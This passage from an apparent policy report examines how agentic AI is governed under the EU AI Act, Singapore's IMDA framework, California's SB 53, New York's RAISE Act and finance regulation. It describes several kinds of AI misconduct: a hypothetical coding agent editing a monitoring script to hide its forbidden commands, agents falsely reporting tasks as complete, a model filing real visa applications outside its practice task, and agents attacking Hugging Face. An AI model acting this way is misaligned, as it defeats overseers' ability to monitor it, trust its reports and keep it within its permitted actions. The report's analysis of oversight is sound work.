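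Companies also have to test whether such boundaries hold. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had a consultancy test its internal agent with seven user accounts across four areas of the business, to see whether anyone could obtain figures they had no right to see. IMDA reports that in a trial by Google and Singapore's government, an agent helping people apply for social assistance put unnecessary personal details in the application in a significant number of cases. Access controls would not have prevented this, because the agent was allowed to have the details.

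IMDA acknowledges that most access systems assign fixed permissions to a single identity. These systems work poorly when an agent serves several people with different access rights, or when it creates other agents and delegates work to them.

### What the agent may do alone

An agent's danger depends on how much it does without a person as well as on how much it can affect, and Safin and Balta (2026) separate the two in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. An agent that only reads new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page can run almost unsupervised. One that files contracts or makes payments can affect much more, and they argue that people should be more closely involved in its work. They also point out that approving an action, such as a payment, does not make it easier to undo.

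IMDA similarly advises organisations to consider, before deployment, how much error the field tolerates, how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse the changes. For example, an agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day but can't take back an email it sent to a customer. For routine work, IMDA suggests making the agent follow a fixed procedure instead of letting it plan every step.

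Dayos, a company that automates office work, used this kind of assessment for its own IT helpdesk. It scored each type of ticket by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, low severity and fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | Proposes a solution and acts when the user confirms; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
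| 30%, moderate severity and partly reversible | Failed connections between systems, corrections to accounting categories | Finds the cause and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10%, high severity and hard to reverse | Security changes, updates to live software | Nothing; people do the work |

No engineer reviews most of these tickets before the agent acts, and Dayos relies on the audits to find mistakes. This seems sensible for a password reset. It is less convincing for an access request, because if access was mistakenly granted, the person will still know what they read after the company withdraws the permission.

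Testing should determine how much freedom an agent gets. IMDA recommends checking whether it calls the right tools, with the right permissions and in the right order, and whether it asks for approval when required. Testers should run the same task several times, since an agent can behave differently each time, and should test agents both individually and together. The testing kit IMDA launched in October also covers whether safeguards work as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

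IMDA advises releasing agents gradually after testing. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for less critical systems, and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and a list of approved tools before it began extending access to other agencies. An organisation should also review an agent again when its model, tools or working environment changes, because even a small change in a complex system can have large effects.

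### What needs a person's approval

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, for irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletion, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its work. Users should also be able to set their own limits, for example on the price of a purchase.

Safin and Balta distinguish two ways for an agent to pause for human review. A checkpoint stops the work at the same point every time, so an auditor knows where to look. With escalation, the agent pauses when it judges that it needs help, for example because its information is contradictory. Escalation saves reviewers time but depends on the agent recognising its own limits. An irreversible action therefore needs a checkpoint, because an agent that is confidently wrong will not escalate.

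Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has different approval rules for different actions. It reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. When the agent proposes a complicated command, it adds a plain-language explanation. Permanent permission reduces interruptions, but a single approval then covers many later actions. Tencent therefore requires fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious, even if the developer has already approved that type of command.

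Approvals can also become a formality. In the recruitment example, the employer could require the manager to approve the 70 rejections. Spending two minutes on each CV would take her two hours and twenty minutes, but if the agent showed her a list with one button, she could approve them all in a second. The employer's records would show human approval either way. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, keeps human checkpoints at the shortlist and the final choice and shows recruiters the reasons for each score. A checkpoint at the shortlist protects rejected applicants only if the recruiter also looks at some of them.

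People tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while, which IMDA calls automation bias. Frequent requests also tire reviewers. IMDA tells organisations to measure how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A very low override rate may mean reviewers approve without checking, and very quick responses may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much.

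Neither IMDA nor the companies in its case studies give figures for either measure, and IMDA does not say how low is too low. A 1% override rate could come from careless reviewers or from an excellent agent. An organisation would have to check a sample of approved actions independently to find out which.

Human approval also depends on what the reviewer sees. Nannini and colleagues cite research by Shapira and others on deployed agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. IMDA also warns that the reasoning an agent displays may not faithfully explain its actions. A reviewer who bases her approval on the agent's summary is therefore relying on the agent she is supposed to check. The approval screen should show information from the connected system, such as the recipients and text of emails waiting to be sent.

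Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Nannini and colleagues report figures from the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 agent products. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed formal safety policies, and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. These figures cover only disclosure, so some developers may do more than they publish, but customers can't tell that from the published material.

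Organisations can ask people to make fewer, better decisions. GovTech now lets developers run agents in a sandbox, an environment separated from other systems, where the agents can carry out some commands without asking for approval each time. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the work that depends on an action awaiting approval. The employer's agent could then book interview rooms while the manager considers the shortlist.

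In the last part of the framework, IMDA asks organisations to prepare the people who use agents. Organisations should tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, what happens to their data and whom to contact if something goes wrong. They should also train employees in how agents commonly fail. IMDA warns that people may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work. A recruiter who has never compared CVs herself would struggle to notice when an agent ranks candidates badly, or to do the job when the agent is unavailable.

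### Stopping the agent

An agent needs a way to stop when a limit or a reviewer has failed. IMDA recommends alerts for attempts at unauthorised access and for too many repeated calls to one tool. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should halt the agent until a person has looked at it. In the worst cases, the organisation should shut the agent down and have another way to do the work. If the approval system fails, or no rule covers the type of action the agent tries, the action should be refused by default.

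Some companies build a stopping rule into the agent's task. Cyber Sierra, whose agent answers security questionnaires, ends a run if the agent's answer fails two automatic checks after three attempts. Such rules apply within a company's own system, while a government's power to halt a model comes from other laws.

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that stopping an agent is much harder than Article 14 implies. The article requires a "stop button" or something similar, and assumes that people can understand what an agent is doing and halt or reverse it. But an agent that places orders or moves money may act faster than anyone can follow, and may have no safe state to return to. They also object that the article relies mainly on human attention, when real control needs technical infrastructure such as automatic detection of unusual behaviour.

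In the rejection email example, if the manager needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, the agent sends another 25 emails. If she stops it halfway, 35 applicants have a rejection and 35 have heard nothing. Stopping the agent doesn't recall the emails already sent, so the employer can only write to the first group and apologise. The law may also hold the manager responsible for something she had no real chance to prevent. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge".

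The main reply is that Article 14 sets a result and leaves the means open. A provider has to make effective oversight possible, and it can do so with permission checks, rate limits or automatic halts. Nannini and colleagues read the article this way, holding that oversight has to include constraints outside the model and that irreversible actions may call for prior confirmation, an undo function where feasible, and limits the deployer can adjust. Most of what IMDA recommends would fit within the same duty.

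This is a good answer to the complaint about human attention. It works less well for irreversible actions. No control can recall a sent email, so the provider has to place the stop before the action. Safin and Balta call one way of doing this "write staging", and they class drafts and pending records as easily reversible changes. If the employer's agent held the rejections in an outbox for an hour, the manager could stop all 70. The employer would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for, but applicants would hardly notice the delay. An hour's delay would defeat the purpose of an agent that reacts to cyberattacks.

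With a duty to achieve a result, a provider also has little idea what will satisfy an authority. Nannini and colleagues themselves believe Article 14 calls for oversight matched to each action's risk at the moment it happens, and they say no existing system for controlling agents can do this. Both sides therefore look to the technical standards for more precise rules. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how human oversight can work for autonomous agents and what accuracy means for tasks without a right answer.

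### How far the harmonised standards have come

A harmonised standard is a technical document, written at the European Commission's request, that turns a legal requirement into procedures and tests. Providers don't have to follow it, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume their system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

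Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee. Their first deadline was April 2025, which the Commission later moved to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU. They missed the second deadline too. By October 2026, they had published the standard on quality management, but the others were still in development, according to a research note for the European Parliament reported in the Cypriot newspaper Politis (*Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*). A company can therefore follow a finished standard for organising its compliance work, but not yet for risk management, oversight or security.

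| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft out for comment and vote, May 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Planned for prEN 18229-1 | Draft out for comment and vote, May 2026, under the title "Logging" |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-2 | Working draft, early 2026 |
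| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Working draft, early 2026 |

The row on human oversight is the least certain. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described the first part of the trustworthiness standard as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. A month later, CEN-CENELEC released the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the title of the first part mentions only logging. The committee may have moved human oversight to another document, which would delay an answer to the stop-button dispute.

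In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten their procedure for the most delayed drafts. Normally, national members and others comment on a draft during an "enquiry", and the members then vote on it formally. Under the shorter procedure, a draft that succeeds at the enquiry goes straight to publication, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first edition could therefore appear unchanged even if somebody objected during the enquiry that the draft ignores fast-acting agents. The law firm CMS reported that some members of the committee warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

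People disagree about how well the completed standards will deal with agents. Nannini and colleagues expect the drafts to address agents within their own subjects, and note that the standards organisations have recognised agents as a distinct difficulty. They also cite the Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Few outsiders can judge between these views, because most of the drafts were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in developing the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

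## Monitoring: logs, incident reports and outside checks

An authority can respond to a guardrail failure only if somebody records, notices and reports it. The EU's AI Act divides these jobs between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. American state laws on frontier AI assign them to developers, and only for a short list of severe events.

### From a wrong ranking to the authority

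Suppose that in 2028 an employer buys a recruitment agent from a software firm. The agent is high-risk from the start, the firm is its provider and the employer is a deployer. On 3 March the agent ranks 80 applicants and counts parental leave as unemployment. It rejects all eleven applicants who have taken long leave.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people spot substantial modifications and risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what to record, such as the period of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a recruitment agent has to work out which events to log.

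A sensible log would contain each tool call, the data it returned, the version of the model and its instructions, and any approval a person gave. An agent taking 50 steps a minute would generate 24,000 entries in an eight-hour day, so nobody will read them all. The entries for 3 March would look normal anyway, showing the agent opening a CV, noting a three-year gap, assigning a score and drafting a rejection. Somebody would have to compare the entry with the CV to see that the gap was parental leave.

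Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, but only for logs under their control. Other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different period. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold little more than the final ranking. A rejected applicant who first suspects discrimination more than six months after the decision may find that both companies have lawfully deleted the records.

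The employer does the everyday monitoring. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions, watch how the agent performs and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the agent.

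Article 72 gives the provider a wider duty, called post-market monitoring. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance for as long as customers use it. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the agent interacts with other AI systems. In this example, the provider is more likely than the employer to find the error. One employer might think the rejection of eleven parents was chance, but a provider with 200 customers could see the same pattern in many of their rankings. It would need those customers to share applicant data, and some will be reluctant.

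The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The parents' rejections would probably come under fundamental rights, because most people who take long parental leave are women and EU law prohibits indirect sex discrimination in recruitment. A single misread date is a harder case. Data protection law also protects a fundamental right, and it requires personal data to be accurate. Unlike the other three results, the breach of a fundamental-rights obligation does not have to be "serious". Under a strict reading of the definition, a provider could have to report every case in which the agent got an applicant's dates wrong,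 and authorities would struggle to find the important reports.

In the example, an applicant complains, and on 10 April the employer checks the log and finds the pattern. The employer must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the agent caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it or the employer became aware of the incident. Without the complaint, they might never have become aware of it. Here the last day to report is 25 April, 53 days after the ranking.

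The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. An agent that stores memories changes as it runs, so the provider would need to stop it and save a copy of its state before repairing anything. Once informed, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

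These duties start in December 2027, but data protection law already sets one deadline that can apply. If an agent emails one applicant's CV to another, the employer has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The deadline would not apply if the agent ranked parents last, because that is not a data breach.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

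SB 53 would not require anyone to report the parental-leave error, even if it affected thousands of applicants. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers and lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), without authorisation, that "results in death or bodily injury"
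- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", under two conditions

The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

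Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before any harm has happened. A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, but not if it only damages property. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of property without hurting anyone, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer.

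Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, one of several late amendments made to answer opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The deception category also leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model as a coding agent, and during ordinary work the agent edits a monitoring script so that its forbidden commands no longer appear. The exception for evaluations does not apply, but the company must report the edit only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. Its engineers may disagree about whether the edit was a crude shortcut to finish a task or a sign that the model could hide something worse. If the first view prevails, the state may never hear about the event.

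SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. The protection does not cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill.

California's definition had its first public test in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public broadcaster KQED attributed this partly to the harm requirement and partly to the exception for evaluations, but that exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The harm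 requirement is the stronger reason, because nobody died or was injured. The only remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that met the deception category.

The same definition would also leave out smaller mistakes that a government might want to know about. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

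The White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training. If federal reporting rules become as strict as California's, SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with them in place of compliance with the state rules.

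Reporting by frontier developers also leaves out agents that run on smaller models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it moved between devices. They want independent incident reporting for open models and agents. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with less powerful models. It also does not require a report from a company whose computers a worm infects, though the company may use the state's reporting channel, which is open to the public.

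### Deadlines

California and New York both require developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours and allow more time for most incidents. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* finds that both laws define a critical safety incident the same way, but New York's longer deadline is much shorter than California's.

| Law | Event | Latest time to report | Who receives the report |
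|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident, unless a shorter limit applies | 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware | National market surveillance authority |
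| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery | Police or another suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Department of Financial Services |
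| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority |

Illinois's requirements for disclosure to the state also begin in 2027.

The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. Suppose a developer sees strong signs on Monday that its model caused an injury, and its investigators confirm this ten days later. In New York, the company would have to report by Thursday. California's SB 53 does not define discovery, so the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigators confirmed it, which would give it until 25 days after that Monday. An authority might reject that argument.

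Penalties are small relative to the revenue of large frontier developers. California can fine these companies up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that lawmakers reduced from $10 million. They have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so each fine is less than 0.2% of it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause in California's SB 53 does not mention them. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

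On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for stricter rules. One would shorten the 15-day limit to 48 hours, according to the news organisation CalMatters. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that the state has drafted legislation and that Newsom wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature was due back on 7 December. The 15-day limit remains law unless lawmakers change it.

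Agents' speed is an argument for a shorter reporting limit. An agent that takes 50 steps a minute takes 144,000 steps in 48 hours and more than a million in 15 days. If the agent is still inside another company's network, an early report could help officials warn that company. The developer may not know the cause after two days, but SB 53 already lets it file an amended report when it learns more.

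However, a 48-hour deadline would not help with events that developers don't have to report, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which was outside the definition in August. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. One reason it gives is that the recent incidents came to light through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

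To improve the evidence available after a report, GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, improving methods for tracing an action to a particular agent, and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. This would fill a gap in SB 53, which has no logging rules for agents comparable to Article 12. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

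Developers may also fear that an honest report will be used against them. In the week of Newsom's announcement, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. GovAI suggests testing a safe harbour, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. A broad safe harbour could make it harder for victims to get redress, so lawmakers would need to distinguish protecting the report from protecting the conduct it describes.

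### Internal use and what reaches the public

Internal use means a developer using its own model for testing, training or company work without releasing it to customers. California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model to third parties, so a company can use an unreleased model to write its code for months without publishing one.

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office.

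The framework is public, although the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. The summaries are confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure of these assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The duty to summarise "any" assessments also covers only those that exist. A company that promised regular assessments in its framework and then skipped them would break the law by not following it, but officials would have to notice the missing summaries.

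SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, as it does the internal-use summaries. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies train models of this size, so a detailed account of one incident could easily identify the company, and the office may have to keep the report rather vague.

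Legislators justified the secrecy by saying that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an unrepaired security flaw, but a weaker one for withholding each company's incident count a year later. Outside researchers would need such figures to judge whether a published framework works.

### Who checks the developer's account

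In the EU, the provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own system against the high-risk requirements before selling it, with no outside body involved. Outside assessment is more common for AI in regulated products and for some biometric systems. For most office agents, the first independent check would therefore come from a market surveillance authority, possibly after a complaint.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, for each new model, to summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not require an outside audit, though an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028.

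*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and publish evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The paper concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, because these claims are hard to check without enough capable evaluators.

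Two California laws signed in 2026 are meant to support outside checks on AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors that assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes both laws and lists mandatory third-party oversight among its new proposals. This suggests the two laws regulate outside checkers but don't require every frontier developer to hire them.

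Auditors also depend on the laboratories they check. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. An auditor that publishes a damaging finding may not get early access to the next model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even if they report a danger or take part in a government investigation.

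Since working on *Trust but Verify*, some contributors have joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. These moves give the state and the companies people who understand the subject, but make it harder to find experts with no ties to either.

The November recommendations are that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose who checks them. California would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or technical competence. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, licensed organisations would need enough access to the models for ongoing assessments and would have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

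If the state assigned auditors, they would no longer need to please a developer to be hired again. They would still depend on the developer in some ways, because it would control the computers on which the model runs and employ the people who can explain its behaviour. The state would also need staff who can tell a competent auditor from a poor one. If only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, officials may have to send the same ones back to the same laboratories each year.

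## Agents in finance and medicine

Stockbrokers and medical device makers let software act on its own long before language models were connected to payment services. Their regulators already enforce detailed rules on automated action, while most of the AI Act's technical standards are still drafts. Regulators wrote the finance and medical device rules with fixed procedures in mind, so some of the controls fit agents much better than others.

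### Limits on trading algorithms

A trading algorithm decides whether to place an order, when, at what price and for how much, with little or no human involvement. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers use that access. The broker's systems must check every order before it reaches the exchange. They must block any order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, that has a price or size that looks like a mistake, or that seems to duplicate an earlier one. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so a customer such as a hedge fund can't switch them off for its own orders.

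Knight Capital, an American broker, is the standard example of the kind of failure the rule is meant to prevent. In late July 2012 it installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. When the new code went live on 1 August, old code on the eighth server began sending orders without registering that they had been filled. Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the following year, in the first case under the rule.

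The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which supplements MiFID II, also requires a kill function that lets an investment firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The regulation also requires limits on price, value and volume, testing before release, and alerts within five seconds of the event. Another control disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on.

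A kill function doesn't reverse completed trades. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a perfect kill function would have prevented only the losses after somebody used it. The automatic checks on each order matter more because they act before the trade.

### What carries over to an agent that plans

Suppose an asset manager tells an agent to cut its exposure to airline shares by £20 million before Friday. A conventional algorithm would split the sale into small orders on a schedule that a programmer wrote. The agent could do the same, or it could buy options that gain value when airline shares fall, or ask another broker for a price. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this "solution autonomy", meaning that a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means and can change them along the way.

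| Control | Does it work on an agent that writes its own plan? |
|---|---|
| Limits on the price, size and total value of orders | Yes. The software checks the order, whatever reasoning produced it |
| Kill function | Yes for orders still waiting at a trading venue, but not for emails sent or contracts agreed elsewhere |
| Record of which algorithm placed each order | Partly. The firm also needs the model version, the instructions and any other agent involved |
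| Limit on repeats of one strategy | Partly. An agent can change its strategy slightly each time |
| Testing before release | Weakly. The agent may take a route that no test covered |

The first control carries over best to AI agents because it doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. Both IMDA and Nannini et al. recommend the same design for agents in general, with hard limits set in ordinary software outside the model. American brokers have had to use such limits for more than a decade.

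Limits on single orders are still easy to avoid by accident. If the broker blocks a £20 million sale, an agent trying to complete it may split it into twenty orders of £1 million. A firm therefore needs a limit on the total as well. Rule 15c3-5 provides for a total limit within each broker, since its credit and capital thresholds apply to a customer's combined orders. But if the agent sends half its orders through a second broker, neither broker sees the whole sale, and only the asset manager can add up all the orders.

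Regulation covers delegation between firms less well. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, observe that the trading controls govern a firm's own algorithm, and find no instrument on delegating trading authority to an agent that calls other agents. In the airline example, the asset manager would remain responsible for its orders but might not know that its agent had handed part of the work to an outside agent with different limits.

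### The FCA's statement of November 2026

Trading rules concern firms that already have a licence, but a technology company may build an agent that needs one without realising it. *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 24 November 2026, addresses both groups.

Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. According to The Paypers, a news site on payments, the FCA lists payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice as activities that may require it. The FCA can intervene against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

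Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that general information, such as an app's explanation of how mortgages work, is currently outside financial regulation. If the app recommends a particular mortgage based on the user's salary and debts, the developer may be giving regulated advice. If the app submits the application, it may be arranging credit, and if it pays the fee, it may be providing a payment service. A developer could add any of these features in an ordinary software update, and Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that companies may have to reassess whether regulation applies as they extend a product.

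A general agent makes this harder, because a user can ask for a personal recommendation that the developer never advertised. The FCA accepts that the boundary is complex where models rely on personal context. Meta stayed somewhat clear of that boundary by launching its Muse agent in Britain without access to users' bank balances, according to the Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). Rathi thinks the boundary for AI and advice may eventually have to move, but regards that as a decision for Parliament.

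An authorised firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI agent whether the firm built it or bought it. The FCA expects a firm to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and how to control them "in real time and in stress situations" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*). Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks in their area and provide effective oversight. The FCA's sanctions include fines, public censure, prosecution and bans on individuals.

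Reed and colleagues doubt that this kind of responsibility will keep working, because it assumes the manager can foresee and control what the system might do. When a firm buys an agent, the model's developer has much of the knowledge this requires, and some risks appear only when several companies' components work together. A manager who took every sensible precaution could then truthfully say that nobody foresaw the failure. The FCA's review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, recognised a "potential gap" between an AI system's decisions and the people a regulator could hold responsible.

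The gap is narrower for the firm than for the manager. A bank that owes a customer money still owes it if its agent behaved unpredictably, and the FCA can treat the decision to release an agent nobody understood as the failure. This gives firms a reason to restrict agents until they can explain them, but it gives developers little reason to explain their models. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to take account of developers and integrators too, with the regulated firm still primarily responsible.

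The third part of the statement covers customers who use their own agents to deal with a firm. The firm should work out how it will recognise an agent, what consents exist, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help. The FCA also asks firms to decide whether it is appropriate to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

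A bank can't answer most of these questions alone. An agent may present valid login details, but those don't show whether the customer set a limit of £50 or £5,000. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the Mills review called for consumers to be able to give agents limited, verifiable authority that they can withdraw, and for each agent to have a separate identity. UK law does not define agent identity. The review raised the concern that the standards companies are now developing for themselves will not work together.

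When fraudsters trick a customer into sending them money, UK payment firms must usually reimburse the customer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, warns that a similar rule for agents could expose payment firms to significant losses because agents can authorise payments so quickly. Under such a rule, if a fake shop deceived 10,000 customers' agents into paying £300 each, the sending and receiving firms would each bear half of the £3 million loss. Freshfields suggests that payment firms could share the risk with agent developers by contract.

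One way to avoid the problem is to have the customer confirm the payment. In September 2026 the payment company GoCardless and the food bank charity Trussell tested this with a donation. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes it as the UK's first live account-to-account payment through an agent. The agent discusses the donation and prepares a Direct Debit, and the donor confirms it in a checkout inside the chat. The payer's consent is therefore as clear as on an ordinary website, but the test provides little evidence about agents that make purchases without the user confirming each one. The FCA's consumer guidance also accepts such purchases if the agent stays within limits the user set beforehand.

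The FCA has not entirely settled its position on new rules. It states on its AI page that it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI". Yet in March 2026 it said it would consider whether agent payments need changes to regulation, as Payment Expert (2026) reported. These positions are compatible if the FCA keeps its general approach and amends the payment rules, which depend on a customer's consent to a particular payment. In October the FCA said it would develop a framework for agentic finance with industry and AI laboratories, covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

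### FINRA and the Monetary Authority of Singapore

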